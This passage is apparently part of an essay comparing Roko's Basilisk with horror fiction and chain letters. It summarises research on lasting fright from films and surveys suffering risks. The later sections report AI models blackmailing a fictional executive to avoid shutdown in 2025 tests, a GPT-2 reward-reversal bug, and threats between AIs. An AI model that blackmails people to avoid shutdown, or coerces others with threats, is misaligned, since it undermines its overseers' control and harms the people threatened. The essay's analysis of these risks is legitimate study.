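| "White Christmas" | Convenience and casual revenge | No | No | Nothing | Yes |
| "Lena" | Commerce | No | No | Perhaps to notice exploitation today | Yes, because exploitation is real |
| *The Amazing Digital Circus* | An AI's need for approval | No | No | Nothing | Yes |
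| Roko's Basilisk | Benevolence | Yes | Yes | Help to build the AI | It gives no reason for fear, but some people stay frightened |

Readers don't have to believe in AM to find Ellison's story frightening, so a proof that AM is impossible would do very little to reduce their fear. The basilisk, however, is supposed to frighten people because its premises are true. Once someone sees that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anybody, that reason to fear it disappears. Any fear that remains is the same kind that readers have of AM.

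Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) comes closest to the basilisk's motive, although it has no AI. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. RationalWiki's editors cite it as an objection to the kind of moral arithmetic that would let a good machine torture people, because most readers don't conclude that they would like to live in Omelas.

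The basilisk is also unpleasant in a way that AM is not, because it is meant to be benevolent. Ted clearly doesn't deserve what happens to him, so readers can hate AM with a clear conscience. Roko's AI, however, punishes people for failing to do something good. A conscientious person can always think of money she could have given away, so the accusation may seem fair to her even if the punishment doesn't. But such guilt is very common, and it isn't evidence that anyone will punish her.

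### Threats addressed to the reader

As the table shows, the basilisk is about the person reading it and is presented as an argument, which may explain why it frightens some people in a way that fiction doesn't. Chain letters and "creepypasta" (short horror stories that people copy from website to website) offer a way to test this explanation, because many of them also threaten the reader but contain hardly any argument.

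In 2003 the computer scientists Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma published a study of 33 versions of a chain letter, which they had collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter told people to send 20 copies within 96 hours. It described someone who obeyed and received a fortune, and someone who threw the letter away and died nine days later. It also said it would work on people who were not superstitious.

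The letter has nearly every feature of the popular basilisk: a threat against whoever reads it, a demand for something in return, and no power over people who never see it. Its only evidence is a few anecdotes about strangers. It still circulated for many years, so a lot of people must have made the copies. Some probably did it for fun or in the hope of good luck, but others must have thought peace of mind was worth 20 stamps. Roko's AI would be a much worse bargain, since it demands all of a person's spare money. The reply that many different AIs are possible also works on the letter, because anyone could write one that threatens people who pass it on.

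A chain letter also has a deadline. Someone who throws it away may feel uneasy for four days, or perhaps nine, before noticing that nothing has happened. The basilisk has no date by which it would obviously have failed to come true. This makes the fear harder to disprove by waiting, but it doesn't make the threat any more likely, just as a chain letter would be no more believable if it gave the curse a thousand years to work instead of a week.

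"Smile Dog", a well-known creepypasta from the late 2000s, does something similar with a picture. In the story, an image of a grinning dog haunts the dreams of everyone who sees it until they show it to somebody else. Websites usually print the image next to the story, so by the story's rules the reader becomes a victim. The image is only an altered photograph and looking at it is harmless, but a reader may still sleep badly that night without having been persuaded of anything.

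People can also come to believe in a frightening character who doesn't address them. Eric Knudsen invented Slender Man, a tall figure with no face, for a forum's photo-editing contest in 2009. Five years later, two 12-year-old girls in Wisconsin stabbed a classmate 19 times. They said they wanted to please Slender Man and feared he would hurt their families. The classmate survived, and the courts sent both attackers to psychiatric hospitals. The case was extremely rare and involved serious mental illness, so it is weak evidence about ordinary readers. But it suggests that some people will act on a frightening story without first being given an argument.

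In a tweet quoted by RationalWiki, Jay Rishel joked that the basilisk is a grown-up version of The Game. Everyone who knows about The Game is playing it, and anyone who thinks about it loses. Like the basilisk, it targets readers because they know about it. People find it annoying rather than frightening because losing has no consequences. Causing fear therefore requires threatening harm as well as addressing the reader directly.

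### What the argument adds

The basilisk does seem to frighten people more when they think they are its target. RationalWiki's editors observe that many of the people it upset appear to believe that a copy of them would be them, though the editors give no figures. The pattern makes sense, because to anyone who doesn't hold this view, the basilisk is a story like "White Christmas", in which something terrible happens to a copy and the original never feels it. Both groups read the same argument, so the difference in their reactions must come from whether they think it is about them.

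The biggest difference the argument makes is in how people try to stop being afraid. Someone who can't sleep after reading Ellison can remind herself that he made the story up. That doesn't work as well with the basilisk, because Roko meant it as a serious possibility. Someone afraid of the basilisk has to find the false premise herself or trust somebody who has found it.

Roko's Basilisk is an argument, so it can be wrong, and learning why it fails is enough to reassure some people. Readers can't refute Ted's last line in the same way, because he isn't making a claim. But an argument also gives people who are prone to compulsive checking much more to check than a picture of a dog does.

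The basilisk's form probably also affects who takes it seriously. Many adults would be embarrassed to admit that a chain letter worried them, but an argument about decision theory is more respectable. Someone who is proud of following arguments wherever they lead may feel that she isn't entitled to dismiss it. She can dismiss it without refuting it, just as she can throw away a chain letter without checking whether the man it describes really died.

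But the basilisk is also partly a story. It has a villain with a plan and a name taken from a horror story, and it barely describes the punishment, so readers have to imagine the details. Someone who has seen "White Christmas" could naturally borrow its image of a copy alone in a room for a million years. The borrowed details make the punishment easier to imagine, but Brooker invented them for television, and they aren't evidence of what a real AI would do.

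Readers can also get a story's message backwards. In the MetaFilter discussion, the novelist Charles Stross complained about fans who write to him praising the wonderful future in his novel *Accelerando*, which ends with nearly all of humanity extinct. Another commenter posted Alex Blechman's joke about a company that proudly announces it has built the "Torment Nexus" from a novel called *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. Readers likewise took Roko's warning against a machine as a reason to help build it.

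### The basilisk as a television plot

The *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything", released in April 2025, uses the basilisk but very little of Roko's argument. Colin Ritman, a programmer, creates a computer game called *Thronglets* and believes that the small creatures in it are conscious. He has a breakdown and destroys the code while ranting about a "basilisk". By then Cameron, a games journalist, has stolen a copy and become devoted to the creatures. When an acquaintance tortures and kills some of them for amusement, Cameron strangles him.

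Cameron spends the next forty years finding the creatures better hardware. When the police arrest him for the murder in 2034, he draws a symbol and holds it up to a security camera. The symbol is code that lets the creatures take over the government's central computer. They broadcast a signal, and everyone in the city collapses. Cameron says the creatures are going to merge with human minds and end conflict.

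The creatures never threaten Cameron with punishment. He helps them because he loves them and has seen what a human being did to them. Knowing about them doesn't change anyone's fate, since the signal also knocks down people who have never heard of the game. In this respect the episode is closer to Langford's "BLIT", where an image kills people whether or not they believe in it, than to Roko's post. All it shares with the post is the idea of an AI that means well and doesn't ask permission. A human being commits most of the cruelty, and the AIs are the victims, as in "White Christmas" and "Lena".

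Acausal blackmail would be very hard to film because one of the parties doesn't exist yet, no message passes between them, and the whole plot takes place inside somebody's head. Brooker's creatures exist, need help and can do something dramatic at the end. These changes make a better story, but they remove the part of the basilisk that frightened people on LessWrong. Viewers may find the ending disturbing, but it doesn't leave them wondering whether they should have given more money to help create an AI.

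## How long fright from fiction lasts, and whether it changes beliefs

Most students in studies of frightening films can remember one that upset them long after it ended. Many still avoid whatever frightened them, even though they know the shark or the murderer was invented. These studies cover far more people than the few reports of distress over the basilisk, and they show how long fear can last when nobody has argued that the danger is real.

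### Films that people remember for years

In a study published in 1999, the communication researchers Kristen Harrison and Joanne Cantor asked more than 150 students at the universities of Michigan and Wisconsin whether a film or television programme had ever frightened them so badly that they stayed frightened after it ended. According to the University of Michigan's *Scary movies, TV have lasting effects on youth*, 90 per cent described such a reaction from childhood or adolescence. The effects lasted less than a week for about 33 per cent of the sample and more than a year for about 36 per cent. About 26 per cent still felt some anxiety at the time of the study.

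The students in Harrison and Cantor's study had seen the film or programme an average of six years before the study. Just over half had slept or eaten badly afterwards, more than a third had avoided or dreaded the situation they saw on screen, and nearly a quarter had kept thinking or talking about it. One had nightmares about blood for about two months after watching *Jaws*. In *Fear and the Media*, Cantor mentions people who wouldn't swim even in lakes after seeing the same film.

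Steven Hoekstra, Richard Harris and Angela Helmick were independently doing almost the same study at Kansas State University. *Men's and Women's Different Autobiographical Memories* (Harris, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2000) reports that nearly everyone in the Kansas study also had a vivid memory of this kind. Half of them had been 11 or younger when they saw the film, on average about eight years earlier.

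Later studies found much the same. Sarah Erickson and Harrison asked people about frights they had before and after the age of 13. The University of Michigan's *Long-term fright reactions extend beyond scary movies, TV shows* (2016) reports that 93 per cent recalled a lasting fright from childhood and 72 per cent recalled one from their teens or adulthood. Of the childhood frights, 39 per cent had effects that lasted for years. The university says nearly 220 people took part, but the percentages fit about 178 people, so some participants probably didn't answer those questions. In the Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *What scared you as a child?*, the vast majority of 631 students in eight countries could describe a childhood fright in great detail.

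All these studies relied mainly on students. Brian Johnson's 1980 study is a better guide to how adults react, because he questioned a random sample of them. Forty per cent said that a film had at some time disturbed them "a great deal", and the median disturbance lasted three days. Johnson judged from their descriptions that about 19 per cent of the whole sample had suffered a significant stress reaction for at least two days.

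Very occasionally, a film seems to have helped set off an illness. Cantor mentions psychiatric reports of patients who developed disabling anxiety, sometimes lasting weeks, after watching films such as *The Exorcist*. A few needed hospital treatment. Most had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but they were also under other stress. Case reports can't show how often this happens, and a film that millions watch will reach some people who were about to become ill anyway.

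### How far to trust the memories

Harrison and Cantor asked about a reaction that had outlasted the film, and students may have chosen the worst one they could remember. The figures exclude frights that ended soon after the film. A student who had watched 50 frightening films and reacted badly to one would count as having a lasting fright. The figures therefore don't show that a third of frightening films leave people afraid for over a year.

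Harris and colleagues argue that forgetting and embarrassment would both make people report less fear than they had felt, so the real effects may have been stronger than those reported. This argument is reasonable for whether people ever had such a fright, but less convincing for how long the fear lasted, because the frights people remember ten years later are likely to be the ones that lasted longest.

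People can also misremember how strong a fear was. *All's Bad That Ends Bad*, an experiment with horror film clips, found a "peak-end" bias, in which people judged their past anxiety largely by its worst moment and by how they felt at the end. People may therefore remember a film with a terrifying last scene as more frightening than it was.

People can also be wrong about what started a fear. Chin (2008) notes in *The Reliability of Retrospective Methods for Exploring Onset of Height Fear* that earlier research found such recollections highly unreliable. Someone who has always disliked deep water may sincerely blame *Jaws* because the film is an easy explanation.

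Experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who have seen something with people who haven't. In 1991 Cantor and Becky Omdahl showed schoolchildren dramatised scenes of a drowning or a fatal house fire. Children who had watched the drowning were less willing to go canoeing, and those who had watched the house fire were less keen to light a fire in a fireplace. So fiction can make children more cautious about real activities, although this experiment can't show whether the caution lasts for years.

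### What makes a fright last

Age makes a large difference. In Harrison and Cantor's study, the younger people were when they saw something frightening, the longer it affected them. The effects also lasted longer for people who watched because somebody else wanted to. Enjoying thrilling films gave children little protection.

Harris and colleagues asked 233 students about a frightening film they had seen on a date, and all but three remembered one. Most had seen the film between the ages of 16 and 19, and more than half remembered feeling generally anxious afterwards. But on a scale from 1 to 7, men rated how much the film would scare them now at an average of only 2.2, and women at 3.3. These ratings are the students' own predictions, and their reactions might have been different if they had watched the film again.

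Cantor explains that very young children react most to things that look frightening, such as the Incredible Hulk, while older children are more afraid of realistic and abstract dangers. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, upset older children more than younger ones. The basilisk doesn't look frightening and takes some effort to understand, so it would probably mean little to a six-year-old. A teenager could understand the threat but not know enough to see what is wrong with it.

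How people calm themselves or others also depends on the kind of danger. In an experiment with *The Wizard of Oz*, reminding themselves that the story wasn't real made older primary school children less afraid, but it didn't help younger ones. When a danger could really happen, adults usually explain that it is unlikely. Cantor warns that calming someone is much harder when the reassurance "can only be partial or probabilistic". Someone who truthfully tells a frightened reader that the basilisk is extremely improbable has the same difficulty. It may help more to explain that the AI would gain nothing by punishing her.

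Research on television news gives some idea of how people react to frightening stories they believe are true. In a study published in 2012, Karyn Riddle asked 328 students whether a news report had frightened them between the ages of 2 and 10. Half remembered one, most often about terrorism, murder or kidnapping. Far more people, 90 per cent, remembered a fright from fiction in Harrison and Cantor's study, but that study also asked about the teenage years. Young children also watch less news, and journalists don't add frightening music, so the comparison doesn't show that people are less afraid of things they believe.

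Riddle's students remembered more fear when a report had seemed personally important to them and when they had kept thinking about it. The popular version of the basilisk encourages both, since the threat is to the reader and thinking about it is supposed to be dangerous. But the fear could have come first, because a terrified child will naturally think about the report more and regard it as important.

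### How a story can persuade

Stories can change people's beliefs as well as frighten them, and these are separate effects. Psychologists often explain the change in beliefs by "narrative transportation", which means being so absorbed in a story that you stop noticing your surroundings, picture the events clearly and feel strongly about the characters. An absorbed reader has little attention left for objections. She may also remember the events somewhat as she remembers her own experiences, so they come to mind easily when she later considers how likely something is.

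In some of the experiments that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000, students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students who were most absorbed in the story were the most likely to hold beliefs that fitted it, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Presenting the story as fiction rather than journalism made little difference. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so some students may have become absorbed because the story matched what they already thought.

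Stories in general have a modest effect on beliefs. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined the results of dozens of experiments and found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading or watching a narrative and holding the beliefs it favoured. A correlation of 0 would mean that the story made no difference, and 1 that it completely determined what people believed.

Transportation may explain why the LessWrong commenter felt that hell was more probable after reading Joyce's sermon. He called his reaction only mildly disquieting. His comment illustrates how a story can change someone's sense of what is likely without changing their considered opinion, but we can't tell from one comment how often this happens.

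Roko's original post is unlikely to transport readers, because it has no characters to care about and a lot of jargon. A video with ominous music and a narrator who addresses the viewer would probably absorb people more. A viewer absorbed in such a video may find the basilisk plausible without having accepted its premises one by one. Reading the argument in plain prose could help her notice how many she doubts.

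### Stories about AI and opinions about AI

Much of the research on AI fiction is about opinions on policy, not fear. Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, which would have reminded them of killer robots.

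Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were more opposed still if they had just answered the questions about films. The link with viewing could simply mean that people who distrust such machines enjoy films about them. The effect of question order on devoted viewers is better evidence that films affect opinions, because the order can't have changed what anyone had watched. But that result comes from a small part of the sample, and results from small groups are often misleading. After an earlier survey, Carpenter had concluded that people fear these weapons because the weapons themselves are scary, whatever campaigners call them.

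A British survey of 1,078 people, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), also found plenty of anxiety but little sign that it came from particular films. It asked about eight common ideas of what AI might do, including that computers might become "more powerful than us". Of those who had heard of AI, 44 per cent recognised this idea, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true. People were slightly more concerned about depending too much on machines and about losing jobs and relationships to them.

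Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. But people often forget where they got an idea, and a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which most people see much more often in films than in their own lives. Cave and colleagues thought the numbers were too small to support a conclusion and recommended more research on where such ideas come from. They also ran their survey before ChatGPT came out, when few people had talked to an AI that could hold a conversation.

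Stories can change one attitude without changing a related one. Across three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. It found no evidence that the fiction reduced their trust in government or their belief that they could influence politics, though many people would have expected both. So a frightening story about AI may not make people more afraid of AI in general.

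The larger recent experiments have used news and campaign messages instead of films. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing.

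The five short news items about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale they rose by 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. People still considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, and the news items did not consistently make them less concerned about those harms. The experiments did not measure whether anyone lost sleep or whether the change in opinion lasted.

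In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction do less to mobilise the public than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. One reason they give is that extinction has no "self-referential anchors", meaning nothing that people connect with their own lives. The basilisk threatens the reader personally, which might help explain why it upset people who could discuss the end of the world calmly. However, Trippenbach and colleagues were studying what moves people to act, and several of them work in campaigning and had a practical interest in the answer.

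No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether a film, series or story about AI leaves people with a lasting fear of AI. There are also no published figures on how many viewers *The Amazing Digital Circus* frightened, or for how long.

### Comparing the basilisk with frightening films

The table sets the 2016 LessWrong survey beside two of the film studies.

| | Basilisk survey (2016) | Harrison and Cantor (1999) | Johnson (1980) |
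|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,518 readers of LessWrong and related sites, average age about 28 | More than 150 students | A random sample of adults |
| What the question covered | One argument | Any film or programme from childhood or adolescence | Any film they had ever seen |
| How many reacted | 53% worried for at least a few seconds | 90% had a fright that outlasted the film or programme | 40% felt disturbed "a great deal" |
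| How long it lasted | Two days or more for 3.5%, over a year for 0.3% | Over a year for about 36% | A median of three days among those disturbed |

Lasting fright looks much more common from films than from the basilisk, but the film studies covered everything people had ever watched, or everything from their youth, while the basilisk is a single idea. In Johnson's study, 19 per cent of adults had had a stress reaction of two days or more to a film. If each adult had seen 200 films, all equally likely to cause such a reaction, the chance for any one film would be only about 1 in 1,000. If only ten of those films were frightening enough to cause one, the chance for each of the ten would be about 2 per cent, which is not far from the 3.5 per cent of people who worried about the basilisk for at least two days.

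Nobody knows how many frightening films the adults in Johnson's study had seen, so this calculation can't show whether the basilisk or a typical frightening film is more disturbing. It does show that the two could be about equally disturbing, even though far more people have had a lasting fright from films.

The questions also measured different things. Johnson counted only reactions he judged significant stress, while the LessWrong survey counted any worry, which makes the basilisk look worse by comparison. But Harrison and Cantor counted people who still avoided the sea years later, even if they rarely thought about sharks. In the LessWrong survey, someone who calmed down within an hour but avoided the subject for five years would have answered "an hour".

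The two groups also differ in age. Many of the people frightened by films were about 11 at the time, while most respondents to the LessWrong survey were probably adults when they read about the basilisk. Younger viewers stay frightened for longer, so age may explain some of the gap in duration. There are no figures on people who first learned of the basilisk as children.

No study seems to have directly compared the basilisk with fiction. In a LessWrong discussion, one person who considered the basilisk ridiculous said that the hells in Banks's *Surface Detail* were fairly disturbing, because the novel had made simulated torture easier to imagine. This suggests that imagining the torture can upset someone who rejects the basilisk argument. Another reader thought the same hells were ugly and vulgar but not very disturbing.

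A proper test would randomly assign adults to read Roko's argument, a story such as "Lena", or a version of the argument that threatens a copy of somebody else. Researchers would then ask about worry, sleep and belief the next day and again some months later. If the version about somebody else caused much less worry than the original, that would be good evidence that the personal threat matters more than the image of torture. The researchers would need to screen out people prone to obsessive worry and give everyone the counterarguments afterwards, so they would learn least about the readers most likely to be badly frightened.

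## Which of these scenarios could happen?

A story can frighten people even if nothing like it could happen, so fear is a poor guide to which of these futures is likely. A small group of researchers studies the question under the name "suffering risks", or s-risks. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, quotes the usual definition: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts".

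People kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, many of them after miserable lives. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) does not count even this as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to be several orders of magnitude greater.

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of some other aim, as in factory farming. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes suffering on purpose, out of cruelty, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. A natural s-risk, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involves no powerful agent. Ellison's AM and Roko's AI both harm people on purpose, while the suffering in "Lena" is incidental.

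### An AI that hates people

A machine like AM could exist only if someone built an AI that nobody could stop and that valued human suffering for its own sake. Most researchers who fear superintelligence expect it to be indifferent to suffering instead. An AI could have almost any goal, and very few goals involve human suffering. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone to get at the Earth's raw materials, but keeping people alive to torture them would waste resources it could turn into paperclips.

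An indifferent AI might not kill people. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants only resources. If it is patient, it gains more by taking part of what people produce each year than by ruining them, much as a sensible autocrat taxes his subjects. The worst outcome would require that people could neither punish the AI nor move to a rival, and that the AI cared little about the future. The argument assumes that people can make something the AI couldn't get more easily without them, which is doubtful for a superintelligence. But neither this AI nor Bostrom's paperclip maker would hurt people out of hatred.

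An AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably be indifferent to suffering, but developers try to make AI care about what people care about. If an AI's goals involve suffering, an error could reverse them, just as a thermostat wired backwards heats a room that is already too hot. S-risk researchers call this kind of failure a "near miss".

OpenAI had a minor accident of this kind in 2019, while training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to give any continuation a score, r. The training then adjusted GPT-2 to maximise

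R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets how much the difference matters. The subtracted term is a penalty for straying from natural text. Without it, the model would have drifted into gibberish that happened to score well.

Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty was apparently reversed twice and so kept its original sign, which meant the model was trained to maximise −r − β log(π/ρ). It still wrote natural English, but was now trained to get the lowest possible score. The instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model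 soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

The GPT-2 accident shows that a small mistake can turn a good goal into its opposite, but it is much weaker evidence that a powerful AI could become like AM. GPT-2 could only write, and its reversed goal was to produce text that people disliked. A model with reversed goals would also tend to behave badly from the start, so its developers would probably notice before giving it any power, unless it was capable enough to hide the problem. Even if it gained power, it would have no special reason to single out people who had not donated to its creation.

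DiGiovanni argues that bringing an AI slightly closer to human values could make near misses more likely, even if it made other disasters less likely. He therefore doubts that work on aligning AI with human values reliably reduces s-risks.

An AI might also learn to be vengeful, either because its training rewarded harming competitors or because it imitated vengeful people. DiGiovanni's example of imitation is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in 2023 for hostile replies. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes experiments at the Center on Long-Term Risk that train models to be spiteful in simple games and then test whether they are spiteful elsewhere. These experiments can help explain how spite might arise, but they are not evidence that other models are already spiteful, because the researchers deliberately made these ones so.

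Cruel people are a more familiar danger. A dictator with a sufficiently powerful AI could make many people suffer, even if the AI hated no one. But in the 2017 talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel considers evil intent perhaps the least plausible route to an s-risk and worries more about accidents and conflict.

### Threats that somebody actually makes

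An AI can threaten people without hating them. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude and models from several other companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down.

This is ordinary blackmail. In the story, the executive exists at the same time as the AI, receives a message from it and can still comply. None of this is true of the people Roko's AI threatens. The best response is also different, because ignoring the threat makes it pointless in the basilisk's case but may not when a blackmailer already has the evidence.

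The Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly concerned with threats between powerful AIs. For example, if one AI cares about the welfare of all conscious beings and its rival doesn't, the rival could threaten to create billions of suffering digital minds unless the first AI gives up some of its resources. The rival would only need to know that the first AI wanted to prevent the suffering, and it wouldn't have to enjoy the suffering itself.

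DiGiovanni argues that very intelligent machines might carry out such threats even though both sides would usually do better to reach a deal, just as rational human opponents sometimes go to war despite having the same incentive. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how this can happen when each side has private information about its own strength.

Suppose two AIs are competing for something worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting. One thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it expects to gain 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight. The other thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, so it expects to gain 50. They can't split 100 so that the first gets at least 60 and the second at least 50, so they fight and destroy 20 that they could have shared. If both had known that the true chances were 70 and 30 per cent, the weaker AI would have expected to gain only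 20 from a fight. Both would then have done better with any deal that gave the stronger one between 60 and 80.

AIs that could inspect each other's code might share such information more easily than governments do. But they might also find it easier to make threats they couldn't withdraw, so it isn't clear whether they would fight more or less often than people. Threats have led to disaster many times in human history, but no AI has yet made one on anything like this scale.

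Taylor wants to measure traits that would make such conflicts more likely, including tendencies to make large threats or punish wrongdoers too severely. She admits that results from current models may not apply to much more powerful ones. She also asks whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. An AI that had learned never to give in might retaliate far too harshly, whereas a person can ignore the basilisk without hurting anybody.

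Conflict between AIs could harm an enormous number of people or digital minds, but it wouldn't single out people who had read about the basilisk. The aggressor would choose victims its opponent valued, regardless of what they had donated years earlier.

### Digital minds that people mistreat

For something like "White Christmas" or "Lena" to happen, people would have to create digital minds that can suffer and then find it convenient or profitable to mistreat them. This wouldn't require a hostile AI or a superintelligence. The mistreatment is easy to believe because slaveholders and factory farmers also caused suffering, mostly because it was profitable and they gave their victims little moral consideration. Baumann adds that people might make digital minds suffer in scientific experiments or for entertainment, as they once did with gladiators.

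It is much less certain that a digital mind could suffer. Daniel, who opened his talk with the story of Greta's copy, said that few current theories of the mind rule this out in principle. He thought a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a human brain might be one way to create such a mind. Nobody has made such a simulation, and today's language models differ from one because they learn mainly from text and don't copy anyone's brain.

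What language models write about themselves doesn't settle whether they can suffer. In September 2026, a project called the AI Torture Chamber spread widely online. According to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), the project took a small model and added a pattern of numbers, which researchers had linked to pain, to one of its internal layers. When the pattern was six times its baseline strength, the model wrote, "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." Some people who saw this wanted the project shut down.

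The sentence is distressing but poor evidence of suffering. The model had learned from what people write when they are in pain, and the experimenter was pushing it towards that kind of text. It might have written the same words whether or not it felt anything. For similar reasons, a model's denial that it suffers would prove little. Daniel worried about the opposite case, in which people create simple minds that can suffer but can't tell anyone.

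The 2024 paper *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* sorts possible futures by whether AI systems are conscious and whether people believe they are. It ranks AI suffering as the greatest of the four main risks it considers, because a great many AI systems could suffer severely. This risk is mostly limited to futures where AI systems are conscious. "Lena" depicts such a future, in which people have created a conscious mind but treat it like any other software.

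Companies already disagree about how to act under this uncertainty. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic banned prolonged and needless cruelty towards its models (Shanklin, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, 2026). The rule took effect on 12 November. A reader's summary in Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) says that users may still express ordinary frustration, criticise Claude and test it with hostile prompts. It says Anthropic acknowledges there is no evidence that Claude can suffer, but thinks the uncertainty justifies caution. The ban drew a backlash, partly from people who objected to treating software like a person.

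Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, opposes treating AI systems as beings whose welfare needs protection. He argues that they aren't conscious and don't suffer. His claim is hard to assess because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness or suffering in AI systems.

Even if he is right, a ban on cruelty might also keep users from getting into the habit of it, as SmarterArticles suggests. That would be a reason to have the ban even if Claude feels nothing.

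If digital minds can suffer, the danger will depend partly on how hard it is to prevent their suffering. DiGiovanni thinks mass suffering of this kind is unlikely if people can easily design useful minds that suffer little or not at all. If designing such minds is hard, some people may not bother.

### What the basilisk would need

More things would have to be true for Roko's Basilisk to happen than for any of these scenarios. For example, there would have to be accurate copies of particular people, and those people must have been able to predict what the AI would do.

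| Scenario | Does it need a superintelligence? | Must digital minds be able to suffer? | Must a threat work without a message? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that hates people | Yes, to do what AM does | No | No | Cruel rulers, and OpenAI's reversed reward |
| Ordinary threats by AIs | No | Only if the victims are digital | No | Human blackmail and war |
| Mistreated digital minds | No | Yes | No | Slavery and factory farming |
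| Roko's Basilisk | Yes | Yes, if the AI punishes copies | Yes | None |

Even if the basilisk existed, it might not count as an s-risk. Roko's AI threatened only a limited group of donors, so to cause suffering on a cosmic scale it would have to make huge numbers of copies of them or punish them for a very long time.

The main objection to Roko's argument wouldn't apply to an AI that wanted revenge for its own sake, because such an AI wouldn't need the punishment to achieve anything. DiGiovanni notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter others, and an AI might acquire a similar attitude. But it would no longer be the benevolent AI Roko described. It could resent people for creating it as easily as for failing to help, so obeying it would be no safer than ignoring it.

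### Are s-risks worth studying?

People disagree about how likely s-risks are partly because they define them differently. If humanity settled thousands of planets much like Earth, the total suffering could far exceed all the suffering in history, even if most people had good lives. In *S-risks* (2022), the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers suffering on that scale quite likely, but guesses that the chance of a future worse than extinction is very low, and much lower than the chance of extinction.

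Daniel is less reassuring, arguing that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by a superintelligence, because someone who takes extinction seriously needs only a few more assumptions to reach an s-risk. He also warns that people tend to underestimate dangers that have never happened. But even a few more assumptions can make an outcome much less likely, and one of them is that a powerful AI would have some use for suffering minds. Neither Daniel nor 80,000 Hours offers a calculation that could settle the disagreement.

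Besides their probability, one argument against working on s-risks is that nobody knows much about how actions today will affect the distant future, so a well-meant attempt to prevent suffering could make it worse. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, notes that reducing one risk may increase another. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the example of preventing extinction, which someone mainly concerned with suffering might consider risky if it made the future longer without making it better. Baumann describes his own scenarios as mostly "informed guesses" and says that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

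Multiplying an enormous amount of suffering by a tiny probability also resembles Pascal's mugging. But the only evidence in Pascal's mugging is the mugger's word, whereas researchers can study how wars start, why people tolerate cruelty to animals and how AI systems behave in negotiations. These studies don't give them a precise probability. Some of the work, such as helping AIs to cooperate, would be useful even if s-risks turned out to be extremely unlikely.

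In 2022, 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 50 people were working specifically on s-risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, covers them only in an optional note. It makes sense for a few dozen people to study such a serious possibility, even if it is very unlikely, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to fear that an AI will single them out for punishment.

### Has the basilisk made s-risks harder to discuss?

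Some people think that mockery of the basilisk has discouraged discussion of more plausible dangers, as one respondent to the 2016 LessWrong survey complained. This could easily happen because the ideas sound alike. Someone who knows only the basilisk may hear that researchers are studying AIs that could use the suffering of digital minds as a threat, and assume that the researchers believe Roko's argument.

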